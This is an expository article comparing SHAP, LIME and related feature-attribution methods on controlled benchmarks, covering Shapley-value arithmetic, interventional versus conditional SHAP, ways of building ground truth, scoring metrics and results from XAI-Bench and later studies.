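# Comparing feature-attribution methods on controlled tests of feature importance

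## What SHAP and LIME compute, and what it means for a model to use a feature

Feature-attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each input, or feature, mattered to it. For example, a bank's model might take an applicant's income, age and number of open accounts and return a probability of default. The method would give each of these three features a score. The most widely used methods treat the model as a black box, meaning they only need to send it inputs and read its outputs. They therefore work both on models whose owners keep them secret and on neural networks whose millions of weights are public but can't be understood by reading them.

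Local attributions concern one prediction, such as the risk score of one applicant, while global attributions concern the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Analysts often compute a global score by averaging the absolute values of many local ones.

SHAP and LIME are the dominant methods in practice. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 100,000 citations for the two. Both are perturbation-based, meaning they query the model on altered copies of an input and turn the changes in output into scores. They calculate these scores differently and often produce different results.

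### Why ordinary data cannot settle which attribution is right

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report a comparison by Krishna and colleagues in which six methods explained the same predictions on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same ordering of features and 0 means no relation. On ordinary data, we can't tell which explanation is right because, as Yang (2019) writes in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, "we do not know which input features are in fact important to a model."

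*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of X-ray images from two hospitals, one of them a cancer centre that stamps the time in a corner of its images. A model could learn to diagnose cancer from the stamp. People use attribution methods to find such shortcuts, but nobody has a list of the shortcuts in a natural dataset, so nobody can check whether a method found them all.

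Two obvious ways to check an attribution can give the wrong answer. A reviewer might compare the attribution with what a doctor looks at, but if the model reached the doctor's diagnosis by using the time stamp, the attribution that agrees with the doctor is wrong. Deleting the top-scored feature and watching the output can also mislead. Suppose a model outputs 1 when either of two features is present. If both are present, deleting one doesn't change the output, so the check would miss a feature that the model uses.

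A controlled test avoids this problem because the testers build the data, the model or both, so they know beforehand which features matter. They then compare the attributions with this known answer, called the ground truth. What counts as a match depends on what the attribution methods compute.

### The Shapley value

SHAP takes its arithmetic from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a way of dividing a group's joint gain among its members. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already applied the idea to predictions when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the method its name and its standard form. The features are the players, and the gain is the distance between this prediction and the average one. Feature $i$ receives

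$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ features. The sum runs over every set $S$ of features that leaves out $i$, including the empty set. The function $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the values of the features in $S$ are known, so the square bracket is the change in expected output when the value of feature $i$ is also known.

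The fraction in front weights each set $S$ by the probability that, if the features are revealed one at a time in a random order, the members of $S$ and no other features come before $i$. This happens in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ possible orders. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two sets with one member, and 1/3 for the set with two, for a total of 1. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average added contribution over all possible orders.

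Shapley values have three attractive properties, which *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) describes in terms of predictions. The scores of all features add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Two features get equal scores if they contribute equally when added to every subset of the other features. A feature gets a score of zero if adding it to a subset of the other features never changes the prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that are sums of per-feature scores, only Shapley values satisfy a closely related set of requirements.

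The theorem, however, assumes that $v$ is given. A trained model provides only a function $f$ that requires a value for every feature, so researchers have to define $v$ themselves. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists the ways they have done this and finds that they give very different scores, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless." The mathematics is sound, but the criticism is fair when someone cites the theorem as a reason to trust one particular piece of software.

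The sum also takes a lot of computation, because it needs $v$ for every subset of the features, and 20 features have 1,048,576 subsets. Most SHAP software therefore uses a sample of subsets or orders, or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

### LIME's regression

LIME came a year before SHAP. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the thought that a model too complicated to summarize as a whole may still look simple close to one input. They describe the input $x$ by a row of switches, each on or off: a word is present or missing, a patch of an image is visible or greyed out. LIME flips switches at random, rebuilds the altered input $z$ from each setting $z'$, and asks the model for its output $f(z)$. It then fits a linear model $g(z')=w\cdot z'$ to the results, giving more weight to altered inputs that lie near the original. The coefficients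 $w$ are the attributions. In symbols, LIME returns

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The squared term measures how far the simple model $g$'s output is from that of the model being explained at $z$. The kernel $\pi_x$ gives this error less weight as the distance $D$ from the original input grows, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. $G$ is the class of allowed explanations, here linear models, and $\Omega$ penalizes complicated ones. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues used $\Omega$ to cap the number of non-zero coefficients.

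Lundberg and Lee noticed that a particular choice of these ingredients turns LIME's regression into a way of computing Shapley values. One drops $\Omega$ and replaces the distance kernel by

$$\pi(z')=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(n-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of switches that are on. This is KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any black box. The kernel is infinite when all the switches are on or all are off, which forces the fitted line through the prediction itself and through the value with nothing known.

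LIME has no such constraint. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise, and we explain the input that has both. The Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2. If LIME's kernel gives each input with one feature removed half the weight of the intact input, the best fit minimizes $(1-2w)^2+w^2$, where $w$ is the common coefficient, so each feature scores 0.4. The scores add up to 0.8 although the output is 1, and a different kernel width would give a different total. The ranking is unchanged in this example, but that isn't guaranteed in general.

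Sampling adds noise to both SHAP and LIME. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined how explanations change when an analyst sorts numerical features into bins, and compared those changes with the variation between repeated runs on an unchanged input. For LIME, rerunning the explainer changed the ranking of features more than binning did.

### What stands in for an absent feature

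Suppose the bank's analyst wants $v$ for a set that contains income but not education. The applicant earns 80,000. The model still needs a value for education, and there are two main ways to supply one. The analyst can take the education of an applicant picked at random from the whole dataset, or pick only among applicants who earn about 80,000. Averaging the model's output over many such draws gives

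$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\qquad\text{or}\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],$$

where $x_S$ holds the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ the random values of all other features. SHAP with $v_{\text{int}}$ is interventional SHAP, because it sets some inputs by hand and breaks their tie to the rest. SHAP with $v_{\text{cond}}$ is conditional SHAP. (Some authors write "marginal" for interventional and "observational" for conditional.) A cheaper relative of interventional SHAP uses one fixed reference value for each absent feature, and the general name for whatever fills the gap, be it a single value or a background dataset, is the baseline.

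The choice makes no difference when the features are independent, but when they are correlated it can determine whether a feature gets any credit. For example, the model $f=x_1$ receives two features and returns the first. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and we want to explain the prediction at the input (1, 1).

| Known features | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
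|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the row for $x_2$ differs. Interventional SHAP draws $x_1$ without regard to $x_2$, so the mean of $x_1$ is 0. Conditional SHAP draws $x_1$ from cases in which $x_2=1$. For standard normal variables, the mean of $x_1$ is then the correlation times the value of $x_2$, or 0.8.

There are two orders in which to reveal two features, each with weight 1/2. Under the interventional rule $x_1$ adds 1 whether it comes first or last, and $x_2$ adds nothing either way:

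$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.$$

Under the conditional rule $x_2$, when it comes first, already gives away most of the answer and leaves less for $x_1$ to add:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.8)=0.6,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.8-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.4.$$

Both pairs of scores add up to 1, as they must. For a correlation $\rho$, the conditional scores at this input are $1-\rho/2$ and $\rho/2$. When $\rho$ is close to 1, the two features split the credit almost evenly, even though the model uses only $x_1$. At $\rho=-0.8$ the scores are 1.4 and −0.4, so a feature absent from the formula appears to lower the output. LIME gives the same scores as interventional SHAP here if it sets each switched-off feature to its mean of 0. The model then returns 1 when the switch for $x_1$ is on and 0 otherwise, which the coefficients (1, 0) fit perfectly.

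### The quarrel over the two versions

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional rule, but because conditional expectations are hard to estimate, their software assumes independent features and so in effect computes a different quantity. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the software computes the right quantity and that the conditional definition is wrong. They also used the model $f=x_1$, with two binary features that always agree, and showed that the conditional rule gives the irrelevant feature a nonzero score. Their causal argument is that however income and education are related in the world, each input to the model is a separate cause of its output, so one finds an input's effect by setting it and leaving the others alone.

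Sundararajan and Najmi warned that conditional SHAP can mislead an auditor checking whether a model relies on a forbidden attribute, because it can give that attribute a large score even when the model never uses it. They saw this effect in a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten features, where conditional SHAP gave nonzero scores to the other seven. They also found that it can fail to distinguish between features when data is sparse. If every value in an applicant's record is unique in the dataset, any one of them identifies the record, so the first feature in each order gets all the credit and averaging over orders makes every score equal.

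Interventional SHAP gives a clean answer, but by mixing one person's values with another's, it can send the model a combination that no real case would have. The model's output there may mean little. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats this as a serious flaw, alongside the extra modelling that the conditional rule requires, and concludes that both versions have problems. The objection doesn't apply to $f=x_1$, since the formula is equally valid for unusual inputs, but it matters for a flexible model whose training data included nothing like them.

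Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that interventional SHAP is true to the model, conditional SHAP is true to the data, and the choice between them should depend on the application. To support this, they first trained a model of loan default and had hypothetical applicants reset their features to the average, one at a time, in the order given by each version of SHAP. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional order, because the conditional order had some applicants change features that did not affect the model's output. In a second experiment, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Here conditional SHAP found more of the 40, because when a model uses only one gene from a correlated group, interventional SHAP gives the others no credit.

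The gene experiment gives weaker support than the loan experiment for the view that the right version of SHAP depends on the question. When Chen and colleagues kept interventional SHAP but switched to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, the model itself shared the credit among those genes. Part of conditional SHAP's advantage therefore came from pairing it with a model that was too sparse for the purpose. Still, the two experiments separate questions that are easy to confuse. The applicant needs to know which features the model uses, whereas the biologist cares about what happens in the patient and would accept another model that predicts it equally well.

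*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial, and it classifies several well-known papers in the opposite way to Chen and colleagues. Anyone who reads that a study "used SHAP" therefore has to find out which version it used.

### Four meanings of "important"

Interventional and conditional SHAP differ because people mean different things when they call a feature important. People use the word in at least four ways, and the model $f=x_1$ can illustrate each.

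A feature may be important because changing it changes the output. The direct way to test this is to change the feature and query the model again. Gradients measure the effect of very small changes, and LIME does roughly the same when it perturbs numerical features close to the input. Morris's and Sobol's methods, which come from engineering, measure effects over the whole range of inputs. Morris's method averages the effects of moving one input at a time, and Sobol's divides the variance of the output among the inputs.

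A feature may also be important because it moves the output away from a baseline. At (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 0, and $x_1$ accounts for the whole difference. Interventional SHAP measures this, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input. LIME comes close to measuring it when its switches replace words or image patches with a blank.

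These two meanings are easy to confuse, but they differ even in very simple cases. At the input (0, 0), interventional SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of zero because the output is at its average, yet any change in $x_1$ still changes the output. Conversely, if a bank approves everyone who earns more than 30,000, an income of 80,000 gets a large positive score, although a raise or a modest pay cut wouldn't change the decision. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the output's distance from the baseline and which score each term separately when a model is a sum of one-feature functions. For a rich enough class of models, using such scores to infer how the output responds to changes near the input can do no better than random guessing. The theorem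 rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in the class, but the guarantee does hold for linear models. The paper also reports failures on eight standard datasets and cites a medical study that took Shapley values near zero as proof that certain eligibility rules for clinical trials had no effect.

A feature can also be called important if knowing it helps predict the model's output. Someone who cannot see $x_1$ but learns that $x_2=1$ should raise their estimate of the output from 0 to 0.8, and the variance of the output given what they know falls from 1 to 0.36. By this standard $x_2$ matters, although the model never reads it. Conditional SHAP measures this kind of importance, as do partial-information explanations such as Rule of Thumb, which Rawal and colleagues obtain by predicting the model's output from random subsets of the features. When the model is wrong, a feature may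 help predict its output but not the actual outcome, or the reverse. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) makes this distinction for global scores, noting that methods that divide up the variance of the predictions need only the model's prediction function, so they describe the model and not necessarily the process that generated the data.

Finally, a feature may be important because fixing it guarantees the output. Holding $x_1$ at 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever the value of $x_2$, while holding $x_2$ fixed guarantees nothing. If-then rules express importance in this sense, and Anchors is the best-known method that searches for them around a single prediction. Logicians look for the smallest sets of features that guarantee the output when fixed. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) objects that a feature which belongs to none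 of these sets can still have a nonzero Shapley value. This counts against Shapley values only if the user wants to know which features guarantee the output, because Shapley values measure average contributions.

### Names that clash

Inconsistent terminology obscures some of these differences. Rawal and colleagues call SHAP and LIME "variants of sensitivity analysis" because both perturb inputs and observe the output. Engineers use the same phrase differently. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, contrast system-wide sensitivity analysis with local feature attribution. It is less confusing to reserve "sensitivity analysis" for the methods of Morris and Sobol and to call SHAP and LIME perturbation-based, as Sovrano (2025) does in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*

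The word "sensitivity" on its own is even more ambiguous. Janzing and colleagues use it for the requirement that a feature get a score of zero if the model does not depend on it. Sarpong and Commey use it for nearly the reverse, the requirement that a feature get a nonzero score if it changes the prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues use it in the statistical sense, for the rate at which a test detects what it should.

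Rawal and colleagues use "partial information" to mean that some feature values are known and others are hidden. The term is unrelated to "partial information decomposition", a branch of information theory that splits what several variables reveal about a target into shared and separate parts. Rule of Thumb produces a list of scores, not rules, and these scores can be shown in the same charts as SHAP's. Its name refers to having a rough estimate ready no matter how few features one knows.

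### Where the ground truth comes from

Testers can set the right answer at three points, the easiest of which is the data. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, generate features from a known distribution, such as correlated normal variables, and compute the label from them with a known formula. Because they know the distribution, they can also compute conditional expectations exactly, which they could not do with real data.

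Even when we know which features determine the labels in a dataset, we may not know which ones a trained model uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both determined the label. The network classified every training image correctly but used only the objects at the edge. A test that expected a method to identify both sets of objects would have penalized one that correctly reported what the network used. Many models can predict equally well while relying on different information, which the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect.

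Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights of their networks by hand. Their main network, with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, counts the pixels of certain colours, so they know how much each pixel contributes. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, highlighted the right regions of the image but gave positive scores to some pixels and negative scores to adjacent pixels of similar colour. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides a collection of much smaller hand-built networks, each of which isolates one behaviour, such as two features cancelling each other out. A hand-built network may not resemble any network that training would produce. Zhang and colleagues accept this and treat their test as a sanity check, so they count a failure against a method but don't take a pass as strong evidence for it.

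People can disagree about the right attribution scores even when they know exactly how a model works. In one of Lee and colleagues' networks, the output depends on a feature being zero, much as a medical model's output would depend on a heart rate of zero. They expect the feature to get credit. A method that also uses zero as its baseline gives the feature no credit, because the feature's value is the same as the baseline. That score is correct if importance is measured by distance from the baseline.

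A compromise is to plant a behaviour in an otherwise realistic model. Zhou and colleagues took photographs of birds, assigned the labels at random and then altered the images of one class, for instance by adding a watermark. No real feature of the bird could predict the label, so any model that scored well above 50 per cent had to be using the alteration. They trained 100 models, and 70 per cent exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For these models, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen inside the altered region. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, placing an average of 69 per cent of its attribution inside the region when the region covered 40 per cent of the image. A random map would have placed 40 per cent there. Sovrano plants behaviour in language models without training, by adding an instruction that applies whenever a topic has certain properties, but this provides ground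 truth only if the model follows the instruction.

### How testers score an attribution

Most tests reduce the comparison to a single number, and the usual metrics measure different things. For example, a method might return b, a, c, d when the true order of four features is a, b, c, d.

Top-k accuracy is the share of the k highest-scored features that are among the k that truly matter. The method in the example scores 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2. This measure suits tests in which some features matter and the rest do not. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) applied a version of it to six decision models that followed planted rules. Where any one of several triggers could set off the behaviour, LIME put true triggers in only 0.494 of the top places. KernelSHAP scored between 0.968 and 0.988 on the rules with such interchangeable triggers. Scoring each input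 by deleting it alone gave about 0.65, because the remaining trigger keeps the output where it was.

Rank correlation compares the whole ordering. Spearman's version is $1-6\sum d^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a feature's two ranks, and it gives 0.8 in the example. It works poorly when most features are irrelevant, because the result then depends on how a method orders features that have no true order. Liu and colleagues instead correlate the attribution scores with exact Shapley values, which avoids ranking but assumes that Shapley values are the right answer.

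Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first correct item, so a method that ranks the most important feature second, as in the example, scores 1/2. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of this score over many cases. Sovrano uses MRR@10, which gives no credit for a correct rule below tenth place.

Measures based only on the order of features can miss the difference between interventional and conditional SHAP. For $f=x_1$, interventional SHAP gives the scores (1, 0) and conditional SHAP gives (0.6, 0.4). Both put $x_1$ first, so top-1 accuracy, rank correlation and reciprocal rank are perfect for both. The share of the total score that falls on features the model uses, the measure Zhou and colleagues chose for their altered images, is 100 per cent for interventional SHAP and 60 per cent for conditional SHAP.

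## SHAP and LIME on synthetic data with correlated features

Interventional and conditional SHAP give different attributions when features are correlated. To find out how much this matters, testers need data whose correlation they can set. Liu and colleagues generated such data in 2021 and released their test as an open library, *XAI-Bench*, which researchers were still rerunning in 2026.

### How a known distribution gives reference scores

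Computing conditional Shapley values for a loan applicant requires averaging over people who share some of the applicant's feature values. A real dataset has few such people, and none for most subsets of features.

Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing the features from a multivariate normal distribution. A textbook formula then gives the distribution of the unknown features $U$ once the values $x_K$ of the known features $K$ are fixed. It is again normal, with mean and covariance

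$$\mu_{U|K}=\mu_U+\Sigma_{UK}\Sigma_{KK}^{-1}(x_K-\mu_K),\qquad \Sigma_{U|K}=\Sigma_{UU}-\Sigma_{UK}\Sigma_{KK}^{-1}\Sigma_{KU},$$

where $\mu$ holds the means of the features and $\Sigma$ their covariances. (Liu and colleagues print a plus sign in the second formula, evidently a misprint. With a correlation of 0.8, learning one feature would then raise the variance of the other from 1 to 1.64 instead of lowering it to 0.36.) The testers draw samples from this distribution, run the model on them and average the outputs. Some sampling error remains, but they can shrink it by drawing more samples, whereas with real data the distribution itself is a guess.

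Five features have 32 subsets, so the Shapley formula combines 32 such averages into a reference score for each feature. Liu and colleagues then compute the Pearson correlation between these reference scores and the scores from the method under test. A perfect match gives 1 and random scores give about 0.

The same averages also provide a second measure, faithfulness. For each feature in turn, the testers hide its value, keep all the others, and record how far the expected output moves. Faithfulness is the correlation between the method's scores $w_i$ and the sizes of these movements:

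$$\text{faithfulness}=\operatorname{corr}_i\Bigl(w_i,\ \bigl|\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_{-i}=x_{-i}]-f(x)\bigr|\Bigr),$$

where $x_{-i}$ stands for the values of all features except $i$.

### The design and the scores

In the main experiments, every feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair of features has the same correlation $\rho$, which Liu and colleagues raised from 0 to 0.99. The label is usually a sum of functions of single features. In the linear version with five features, the weights are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The piecewise constant version sums step functions of the first three features only. The nonlinear version is $\sin x_1+|x_2|+x_3^2+e^{x_4}$ and does not depend on the fifth. A piecewise linear version reverses the order of the weights when the sum of the features is negative. Liu and colleagues trained linear regressions, decision trees and small neural networks on 1,000 points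 each and explained the predictions for 100 more.

XAI-Bench tests the official SHAP software, which treats features as independent, along with LIME and several other methods. SHAPR, which comes from *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, estimates conditional Shapley values. The XAI-Bench version does this by giving more weight to training points that resemble the input on the known features. MAPLE uses an ensemble of decision trees to find training points similar to the input, then fits a linear model to them. LIME also fits a linear model, but it uses altered copies of the input instead of real data.

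The table gives scores for neural networks. The first column comes from an early workshop version of the paper and uses piecewise constant labels. The other columns use nonlinear labels, so the first two columns differ in label type as well as correlation.

| Method | Faithfulness, ρ = 0 | Faithfulness, ρ = 0.5 | Correlation with reference Shapley values, ρ = 0.5 | Infidelity, ρ = 0.5 (lower is better) |
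|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.970 | 0.651 | 0.810 | 0.050 |
| SHAPR | 0.977 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.036 |
| LIME | 0.918 | 0.524 | 0.711 | 0.053 |
| MAPLE | 0.647 | 0.478 | 0.530 | 0.019 |
| Random scores | −0.022 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.114 |

Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the model's response to changes in the input. MAPLE did best on this measure but did worse than the other three methods on faithfulness and on the Shapley reference.

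Two further measures separated the methods poorly at $\rho=0.5$. Monotonicity checks whether the output changes in the expected order as the tester replaces features from most to least important. Randomly assigned importance scores got 0.525 on this measure, and no method got more than 0.562. ROAR ("remove and retrain") removes the top-scored features and trains a new model before measuring the effect, so the model is never tested on inputs unlike its training data. SHAP, SHAPR, LIME and MAPLE all scored between 0.43 and 0.47 on ROAR, with standard deviations above 0.05.

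Another method, L2X, did no better than random on most measures, but Liu and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 points, whereas its inventors had used a million. Its scores are therefore poor evidence of how well the method works.

### Does a Shapley reference favour SHAP?

One objection to this benchmark is that it defines the right answer as a Shapley value, which favors methods that estimate Shapley values. The objection holds for SHAPR, whose score of 0.930 shows that it approximates conditional Shapley values well but doesn't show that they are the right explanation. A method could get even closer to the reference values by using the fact that the features are normally distributed. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) does this when it computes conditional SHAP to compare with its own method. On XAI-Bench's data, such a method would use the same formula as the reference.

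SHAP's software estimates interventional values, whereas the reference values are conditional. The two can differ substantially, for example with three features whose pairwise correlations are 0.5, the model $f=x_1+x_2$, and the input (1, 0, 1).

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley value | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 1.00 | −0.42 | 0.42 |
| Size of the change in expected output when hidden | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

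Under the conditional rule, $x_3$ earns credit because its value of 1 suggests that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are high too. Feature $x_2$ gets a negative score because its value of 0 is lower than the other two features suggest. The correlation between the first two rows is 0.81. SHAP software that made no error at all would therefore get 0.81 here, and it would lose points for correctly reporting that the model doesn't use $x_3$. (This is almost the same as SHAP's score in the benchmark, but only by coincidence, since the model and the inputs are different.)

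Sarpong and Commey point out that when two features are perfectly correlated, a feature's interventional and conditional Shapley values can differ by an arbitrary factor. Whether a Shapley reference favours SHAP therefore depends on whether the reference is interventional or conditional.

Faithfulness partly tests the objection because it doesn't use Shapley values. In the example, the last row has a correlation of 0.50 with the interventional values and −0.10 with the exact conditional values, because faithfulness compares signed scores with unsigned changes. Shapley values therefore have no guaranteed advantage on this measure, but SHAP still scored higher than LIME, 0.651 to 0.524.

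Liu and colleagues found the same order when they imitated a real dataset. They measured the covariances of 11 chemical properties of wine, generated artificial wines with the same covariances, and labelled them by their nearest real neighbours. For a decision tree trained on these, SHAP scored 0.534 on faithfulness, SHAPR 0.528, LIME 0.368 and MAPLE 0.034. On ROAR, however, MAPLE led with 0.818, followed by SHAP with 0.780 and LIME with 0.738, while SHAPR's 0.549 was below the 0.698 for random scores. SHAP's lead over LIME therefore doesn't depend on the Shapley reference, but SHAPR's lead over the other methods depends heavily on the measure.

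A newer comparison weakens the evidence that SHAP beats LIME. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, used XAI-Bench to compare their own method with SHAP and LIME, applied to a neural network designed for tabular data. On linear labels, SHAP's correlation with the reference Shapley values was 0.88 and LIME's was 0.89. On piecewise labels, LIME led by 0.82 to 0.67. Neither worked on nonlinear labels, where LIME got 0.13, SHAP 0.09 and random scores 0.07. So SHAP doesn't always win even when the reference is Shapley values. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.810 for SHAP on nonlinear labels. The difference between that and 0.09 is far larger than any gap between the two methods in either study, which suggests that the model or some other detail of the set-up matters more than the choice between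 SHAP and LIME.

Other benchmarks for correlated features have the same difficulty choosing a reference. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) tests a method called DASH on 50 features in ten correlated groups, and defines each feature's true importance as an equal share of its group's importance. In the paper's own words, this definition "presupposes equitable credit distribution within correlated groups", which is what DASH is meant to achieve.

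In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) generated 24 datasets with two features each, varying the correlation between the features and the share of wrong labels. Three versions of SHAP agreed least with their ground truth, while LIME was among the methods least affected by correlation and noise. But in half of the datasets, only $x_1$ determines the label, and their ground truth still gives $x_2$ an importance equal to its correlation with $x_1$. The decision trees they trained on the noise-free versions of these datasets used only $x_1$, at every level of correlation, so a method that reported this correctly would have disagreed with the ground truth. LIME gave $x_2$ credit, which Ayad and colleagues themselves describe as overestimating an unimportant feature. Their ranking is therefore weak evidence about which method best finds the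 features a model uses.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) takes its reference from the trained model instead. Its tabular test lowers one feature by a hundredth of its range and records the change in the model's output. This requires neither Shapley values nor a baseline. But such a small step measures little more than the model's slope at that point, so the reference favours gradient-based methods, much as XAI-Bench's reference favours SHAPR.

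### Higher correlation and more features

As Liu and colleagues raised $\rho$, most methods became less faithful. With linear labels and independent features, most scored above 0.9, but LIME's score fell by as much as 90 per cent when $\rho$ reached 0.99. MAPLE stayed fairly steady on the nonlinear and piecewise constant labels, though its scores started lower. When the model was a linear regression, most methods stayed largely faithful until $\rho=0.75$. MAPLE did much worse on decision trees than on the other models.

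Part of the decline arises because faithfulness compares scores with the change in expected output when a feature is hidden. If one of five independent features is hidden, the other four don't help predict its value, so the typical error in guessing it is 1 standard deviation. This error falls to 0.77 at $\rho=0.5$ and 0.11 at $\rho=0.99$. At the higher correlation, hiding a feature barely changes the expected output, and the change depends on the small part of the feature's value that the others don't reveal. For a linear model, interventional SHAP scores the whole value, $w_ix_i$, so its scores move further from the faithfulness reference as $\rho$ rises, even if they are computed exactly.

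The models may be a second cause. A neural network trained at $\rho=0.99$ has seen only points where all five features are nearly equal, but SHAP and LIME also query it elsewhere. MAPLE fits its line to real training points, which probably explains why it was steadier. (Liu and colleagues suggest a different reason for its consistent results across measures, namely that it combines ideas from several kinds of explanation.)

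Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) reran five methods on XAI-Bench for a conference presentation in July 2026. MAPLE outperformed the Shapley-based methods under high correlation, and the level of correlation affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did. This fits the 2021 results, in which MAPLE performed worse at low $\rho$ but declined less as $\rho$ rose. However, they don't name the measure on which MAPLE won in their abstract, and in the 2021 results MAPLE ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the measure. The finding is a good reason to try MAPLE on strongly correlated data, but it doesn't establish that MAPLE is better at identifying the features a model uses.

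Alkhonini and Fkih also report that explanations got worse as they added features, especially LIME's. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) also found that when LIME explained each of 50 random forest predictions 50 times, its rankings generally varied more with ten features than with five. However, the true coefficients were evenly spaced over the same interval in both cases, so they were closer together with ten features. When the interval was 0.4 to 1, for example, the gap between neighboring coefficients was 0.067 with ten features and 0.15 with five. Features of nearly equal importance are hard to rank, which must explain some of the extra instability.

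Adding features also increases the computation needed for the reference values. Alkhonini and Fkih call exact methods infeasible beyond ten features, which have 1,024 subsets. This is a practical limit, and Liu and colleagues exceeded it by computing reference values for the 11 features of their artificial wines. SHAPR is slow even with few features. It took 324 seconds to explain 100 predictions, compared with 28 for LIME, about 4 for SHAP and 3 for MAPLE.

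### A benchmark with a known attribution for each sample

Another benchmark doesn't vary correlation, so it tests only how SHAP and LIME perform under nonlinearity. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) uses three synthetic datasets, each with 20 features and three classes. Each class has a scoring formula, and the label is the class with the highest score after some noise is added. In the linear dataset, the formulas are weighted sums of five features. The sparse dataset also uses five features, but combines them using squares, sines and products. The formulas in the interaction dataset consist mainly of products of pairs of features, as in $x_0x_1+x_2$.

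Katakam trained one neural network per dataset and random seed and compared his method, AGOP-IxG, with LIME, a version of SHAP for neural networks, and two gradient methods. The simpler gradient method, Input×Gradient, multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the output with respect to that feature. AGOP-IxG does nearly the same, but first filters the slopes to keep directions in which the output changes consistently across the training data. The table gives the rank correlation with the true attribution and, in brackets, the share of the total score that fell on features whose true attribution is zero.

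| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 (0.066) | 0.516 (0.244) | 0.534 (0.402) |
| SHAP | 0.642 (0.160) | 0.511 (0.409) | 0.466 (0.496) |
| LIME | 0.696 (0.172) | 0.358 (0.619) | 0.230 (0.629) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 (0.245) | 0.403 (0.453) | 0.432 (0.526) |
| Input×Gradient | 0.521 (0.299) | 0.400 (0.461) | 0.431 (0.536) |

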